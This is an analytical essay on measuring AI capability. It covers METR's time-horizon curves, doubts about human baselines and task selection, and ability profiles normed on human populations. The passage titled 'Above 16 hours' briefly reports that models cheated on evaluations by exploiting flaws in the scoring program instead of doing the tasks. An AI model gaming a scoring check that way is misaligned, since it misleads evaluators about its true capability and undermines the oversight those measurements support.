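On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, as METR (2026) reports, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If both lie on one curve, they determine its steepness. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of four to one, and 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27, so

β = ln 4 / 3.42 = 0.405

Each doubling of human time therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), or about two-thirds. Eight hours is 0.73 doublings beyond 289 minutes, which gives odds of 0.74 to one and a 43 per cent chance of success.

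The same calculation works for two older models on the original suite. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 at 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are the chances of success on the three curves, in per cent:

| Human time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
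| 4 minutes | 97 | 95 | 92 |
| 15 minutes | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| 1 hour | 47 | 66 | 71 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 39 | 53 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 26 | 43 |

If human time ranked tasks perfectly by difficulty for a model, the model would succeed at every task shorter than its horizon and fail at every longer one. Opus 4.5's success rate instead declines gradually as tasks get longer. Its horizon is nearly five hours, but it would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, so someone who knows only the horizon might trust it too much with a task that short.

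A shallow curve could mean that a model's success is uncertain on every task of a given length, or that the model reliably passes some and reliably fails others. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. They would expect about 60 per cent if only human time mattered and each attempt was independent. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

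*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account, in which a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. This gives an 80% horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the measured 20. For Opus 4.5 it gives 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27, so task length alone cannot explain most of that model's failures on short tasks.

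The steepness of a single model's curve is uncertain, though. Taken literally, the table shows no progress on 15-minute tasks over three models and a slight decline on four-minute ones, which is hard to believe. Nguyen and Fithian report that, on 11 of 12 measures, giving all models the same steepness predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own. The separate values probably reflect some noise. The horizon is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The 43 per cent figure is rough, but the conclusion that success declines gradually doesn't depend on it.

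### Where human time predicts difficulty

Software tasks that take experts longer are generally harder for AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and agreed, except that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Years of mental age had a similar defect on the PPVT-III.

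Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of how models' ability on these tasks has grown, even where its minutes are wrong. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" requires a measure with equal steps, and that no measure of AI capability is known to have them. Hours are equal units of time, but each extra hour of horizon may not represent the same gain in capability.

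Outside software, the time a task takes people is often a weaker predictor of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and that another team found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically useful work. METR found that horizons in other domains grew at similar rates but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons for all valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. This variation is unsurprising because vision models often can't count a stack of blocks, which people can do in seconds.

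Even within AI research, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents completed its real research tasks on their own. In October they succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The odds of success fell by a little over a third when the time doubled, much as on the Opus 4.5 curve. But agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. If both kinds of work take people about the same time, that gap is as large as a 40-fold increase in human time would produce.

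### Whose time it is

The norm group for a time horizon is the people METR timed. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample. If METR had hired people who took twice as long, every horizon would have doubled with no change in the models.

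Familiarity with the work has a similar effect. The contractors are new to each task, whereas an employee already knows the code, the colleagues and what went wrong last time. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job.

For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times from contractors and relied on other figures, mainly experts' estimates. Measurements are especially scarce for the long tasks that determine the horizons of the strongest models. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Long tasks are expensive to measure because timing four people on a 100-hour task, for example, would take ten working weeks of skilled labour.

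ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much these weaknesses matter. METR averages only successful attempts, so hours spent on a failed attempt do not add to a task's estimated length. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally does not change their growth rate. A bias that grows with task difficulty would change it, for example if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

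A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

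### Above 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even the larger suite had become almost too easy to measure models' horizons. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than any in the suite, so METR has to extrapolate.

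With so few hard tasks, decisions about a handful of runs can greatly change the result. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model has cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and METR did not consider them robust. When the curve of success against task length is shallow, small changes in success also have a large effect on the horizon. At the steepness calculated for Opus 4.5, a rise in success from 50 to 60 per cent on tasks as long as the horizon would double the horizon.

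Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite lacks long enough tasks only when the horizon is measured at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours, well within the range of the tasks.

In November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR had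 them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are hard to put on a scale of hours, because the time a person needs to judge an argument well can vary, and extra time may not help someone who judges badly.

### Two days of an employee's work

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in skilled-human time, not how long a model can work unattended. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not imply that a model could take over two eight-hour days of an employee's work. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

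A 50% horizon also means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to check which ones. Retrying may not help much. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so an employer who could recognise success and retry without limit would still have had roughly a third of the work left to do.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

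Two days at work are rarely one 16-hour task. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. An employee's two days might consist of twenty short jobs, some of which a model with a horizon much shorter than 16 hours could do, and a negotiation, which METR's suite does not test.

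OpenAI's figures show how much results on real work can differ from METR's. Its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, five months after METR had put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's horizon at the same success rate on METR's suite is four hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google figure.

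Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam notes that someone who knows the field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time could correspond to well over two hours on METR's scale. That would help reconcile the benchmark with the office data, but it wouldn't help employers, who want to hand over work done by people who already know the job.

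## Ability profiles normed on human populations

A time horizon puts very different tasks on a single scale of hours, so, like a mental age, it hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Several groups of researchers have instead proposed profiles with a separate score for each ability. A profile can show that a model knows more than almost anyone but has trouble tracing one line through a tangle of others. Scoring a model this way still requires choosing which people to compare it with, and the main proposals differ on this.

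### Skilled adults, educated adults and a cross-section of adults

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), Levels of AGI, rates a system against percentiles of skilled adults, meaning people who already have the relevant skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the framework treats intelligence as having many dimensions and expects an AGI to be both highly capable and highly general.

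*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human abilities. Ten abilities contribute up to 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27, including 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, and 0 for four of the other abilities. This total doesn't mean that GPT-4 did better than 27 per cent of adults.

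*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists long-term memory storage among the critical weaknesses of the models tested. It adds that the reference group is clear, but the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). They distinguish ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. People and systems would do the same unpublished tasks with the same instructions and tools, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.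 The only profiles so far are of hypothetical systems, because several faculties still lack good tests.

A fourth proposal, discussed below, uses everyone alive.

| Proposal | Comparison group | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | Percentile |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Points out of 100 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Percentile for each of ten faculties |
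| Romero and colleagues | World population | Level on each of 18 scales |

The choice of reference population can matter more than the system's performance. Suppose a system translates Finnish contracts better than 30 per cent of professional translators. It would also be better than nearly everyone in a representative sample of adults, because few people read Finnish. The comparison with translators is more useful to someone choosing between the system and a translator. The comparison with adults in general shows how unusual the ability is, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a machine is as intelligent as a person.

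Requiring a system to match people on every ability also sets a higher standard than "human level" suggests. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that is above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. Human abilities tend to rise together, so the true share is larger, but more than half of the sample would still fall short in at least one faculty. A system could fail the test and still have a better profile than most people.

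### Averages within a profile

Each of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* combines several narrower ones, so an average can still hide a weakness. GPT-4 scored 8 points for general knowledge, with full marks in common sense, science, social science and history but none in culture. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together so that a strength can't make up for a missing ability. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4's score for knowledge falls from 80 to 6.3. GPT-5 got half marks in culture, and its score falls only from 90 to 87.1.

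The zero now lowers the score sharply, but the figure of 6.3 is arbitrary. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so the calculation must replace the zero with a small number. The published figure matches a replacement of 0.0001, whereas a replacement of 1 would have given GPT-4 a score of about 40. Listing the five results separately avoids the problem.

### Rating what an item demands

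*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates test items, whereas the proposals above score people and models on the same tests. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each item on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate figure accounts for how easily a test-taker could guess the answer.

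Zhou and colleagues wrote a description and three examples for each level and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They checked its ratings of a sample of items against the consensus of five people. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales, so a model can apply the descriptions much as people do. This doesn't show that items at higher levels are harder, since the people also rated the items rather than answering them.

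To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured and plot the model's success rate at each level. They fit a curve to these rates, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and its average score on the same items was 62 per cent. If the test contained many more items at level 5, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3.

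This makes the score criterion-referenced. It depends on the model's own results and the ratings, and no person has to take the test. Adding new models doesn't change the score, which deals with Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection that machines are not a population. Hernández-Orallo also worked on ADeLe. But a reader can't tell from a score of 4.3 how the model compares with people.

### From levels to shares of the world's population

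Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to supply the comparison. They want each level to stand for the share of the world's population that would succeed. If p is that share, the level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B, the base, is the factor by which the share shrinks from one level to the next. Everyone succeeds at level 0. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

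The original scales assumed a base of about 10 for every ability, which can't be right for all of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne test might be at level 4 for modelling minds, though children usually pass it at age four.

Romero and colleagues therefore estimated a base for each dimension, combining some of the 18 scales. They used items from five tests taken by people, plotted the estimated difficulty for the world's population against the ADeLe level, and drew a straight line through the averages. The slope gives the base. For knowledge the base is 5.1, so level 4 means one person in 5.1⁴, or about one in 680. That is about 12 million of the world's 8 billion people, whereas a base of 10 would give 800,000.

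These figures use the formula above, which Romero and colleagues give as their definition. When they calibrate the scales, however, they use a version that adds half a level:

L = log_B(√B / p) = ½ − log_B(p)

With this version and a base of 10, level 4 means one person in about 3,200 instead of one in 10,000. The added half-level doesn't affect the slope, so the fitted bases are the same under both formulas, but anyone who converts a level into a share of people has to know which formula applies.

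The base isn't enough for that conversion in any case, because the fitted lines don't start at zero. For knowledge, the line has a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.80, so an item rated 4 has an estimated difficulty of 0.71 × 4 + 0.80 = 3.64 on the base-10 scale. If the fit uses the shifted formula, this corresponds to a share of 10^(0.5−3.64), or one person in about 1,400. The table repeats the calculation for other dimensions:

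| Dimension | Fitted base | Level 4, from the base alone | Level 4, from the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Attention | 17.2 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 20 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 70 |

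With the unshifted formula, the shares in the last column would be about a third as large. The same level means very different things on different scales, so a profile that shows a model at level 4 in both attention and comprehension would be misleading without the calibration.

The results for spatial reasoning are hard to believe. According to the line, only about one person in 35 would solve an item at level 1, where the demand is slight, and one in 70 an item at level 4. Either the estimates of people's success are far too low or the ratings don't track difficulty on this scale. Each line is based on at most five averages.

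### Estimating how the world would do

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the results. On one item from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, 19 per cent of pupils correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave a model the item, this figure and a description of the pupils, and asked it what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly. They told it to consider differences in age, schooling and health, and how much people forget after leaving school.

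The researchers checked the method on groups whose success rates they already knew. They gave five models the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate for all participants. On ICAR, a reasoning test made up of number series and short verbal puzzles, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

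A simpler method, which assumes that all participants do exactly as well as the group, provides a standard for judging these errors. On ICAR its average error is 6.8 points, roughly twice that of the language models. On TIMSS its average error is 12.9 points, and only two of the five models did better, by less than a point. The models were also worse at ranking the school items by difficulty, with estimates that correlated with the true rates at between 0.53 and 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the simpler method. The two sets of figures don't come from identical samples, but they give little reason to trust the models' adjustments for school subjects.

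The accuracy of the estimates also varied by country. They correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at only 0.02 in a cluster that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this difference as cultural distance from the text on which the models were trained. Most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

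Even a perfect result in these checks would not show that the models can estimate results for the world population. Going from some TIMSS pupils to all TIMSS pupils is much easier than going from pupils to a population that includes babies and people with dementia. The five models disagreed widely when they estimated world results for TIMSS items. DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points, so DeepSeek must have differed from each of the others by at least 34 points on average. Without results from a world sample, nobody can say which model was closest.

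Romero and colleagues compare their scales to the metre, which scientists originally defined by the size of the Earth, and argue that the choice of reference matters little once the scale is fixed. Researchers could then place any group on it, such as nurses or 15-year-olds. This is a good reply to the complaint that no employer cares about the average human. The argument doesn't help with errors in the estimates, because an error in the length of the metre affects all distances equally, while these errors vary by country, subject and the model used to make the estimates.

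### Order of difficulty within an ability

An ability profile addresses one problem with an age label by scoring abilities such as vocabulary and spatial reasoning separately. For the scores to be comparable, the same items within each ability must still be hard for both people and the model. In the comparison with 1,547 schoolchildren, there was a mismatch within mathematics: children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. A single score for quantitative reasoning would combine these skills, so a model could reach the median adult's score while failing sums that nearly every adult gets right.

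Romero and colleagues acknowledge the objection but think there is enough evidence that human and machine errors are correlated, provided researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite the 2024 study of 32 language models in which people's expectations predicted accuracy well. That study averaged over groups of questions, so it supports fitting a curve to the average accuracy at each level, as ADeLe does. It doesn't show that two questions at the same level are about equally hard for a model.

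The ratings also don't always match how difficult people find the items. For modelling minds and social cognition, items rated as more demanding tended to be easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of items at levels 3 and 4, which is plausible. Until someone tests more items, a higher score on this scale can't be taken as a level that fewer people reach.

Calibration improves the unit of measurement most. Once a scale has the right base, each step up reduces the share of people who succeed by the same factor, which was never true of a year of mental age. But the steps are equal only in terms of human performance. Moving an AI system from a level that one person in ten reaches to a level that one in a hundred reaches may take a developer a week on one scale and several years on another.

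### Predicting success on new items

ADeLe's best-supported use is predicting whether a language model will succeed on an item. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. In practice, they get better predictions by training a small statistical model for each language model. The statistical model uses an item's 18 ratings and the figure for guessing to estimate the probability that the language model will succeed.

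They tested this on 15 language models and compared it with predictors that work directly from the question's text. On items similar to the training items, the ratings were about as good as the best alternative at separating successes from failures, and they gave considerably more accurate probabilities. On tasks and benchmarks left out of the training, the ratings did substantially better. An average score can't separate successes from failures within a test, because it assigns the same chance of success to the easiest and hardest items. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that *Nature* has since published the work.

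This success supports the ratings but not the comparison with people, because the predictor is trained only on the language model's own results. Changing the base of a scale multiplies all its levels by a constant, and training can compensate for that. The predictions would therefore be about equally good whether level 4 meant one person in 680 or one in 10,000. Some of the predictive power also comes from how unusual, long or guessable an item is, which has little to do with anyone's reasoning or knowledge.

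The tasks were new to the predictor, but they came from text benchmarks with answers that researchers could mark. Few items required much social understanding or spatial reasoning. Predicting how a model will do with a confused patient or a half-finished project means extrapolating further.

### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) have begun to apply profiles to jobs. They started with their own list of 18 abilities, such as working memory and planning, and had two language models rate how much each of 19,535 benchmark items demanded each ability. They dropped two abilities on which the two models' ratings disagreed. Items that demanded one ability often demanded others too, so they merged the remaining 16 into eight groups. They then estimated profiles for six models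 from Google and OpenAI.

All six profiles had a similar shape. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were strong, while planning, reasoning about the use of objects, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were weak. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning and in combining information.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities they considered most essential. Prunty and colleagues used these points as weights to calculate how well each model suits each activity.

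Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second, so a single overall ranking would have led to the same choice of model every time. The profiles were more useful for deciding which work to try first. At one company, communicating and researching looked promising, while problem solving looked important but less suitable for most of the models.

The scores are only comparative. A model with a higher score suits an activity better, but the score isn't the probability that it will do the work correctly. Prunty and colleagues recommend a trial before any deployment. They checked that their method could recover the profiles of simulated test-takers, but they haven't compared the scores with results at work. They also don't claim that their levels correspond to fixed shares of the human population.

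Asking employees what their work requires raises the same problem that Erdil identified with skills everyone has. Employees rarely chose object permanence or spatial reasoning, so the models' weakest ability counted for very little in the scores. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people use these abilities without noticing. Rating the demands of the work directly, as ADeLe does for test items, would partly correct this, but the ratings would still describe what the work demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised routines, but a model may reach the same result by matching patterns.
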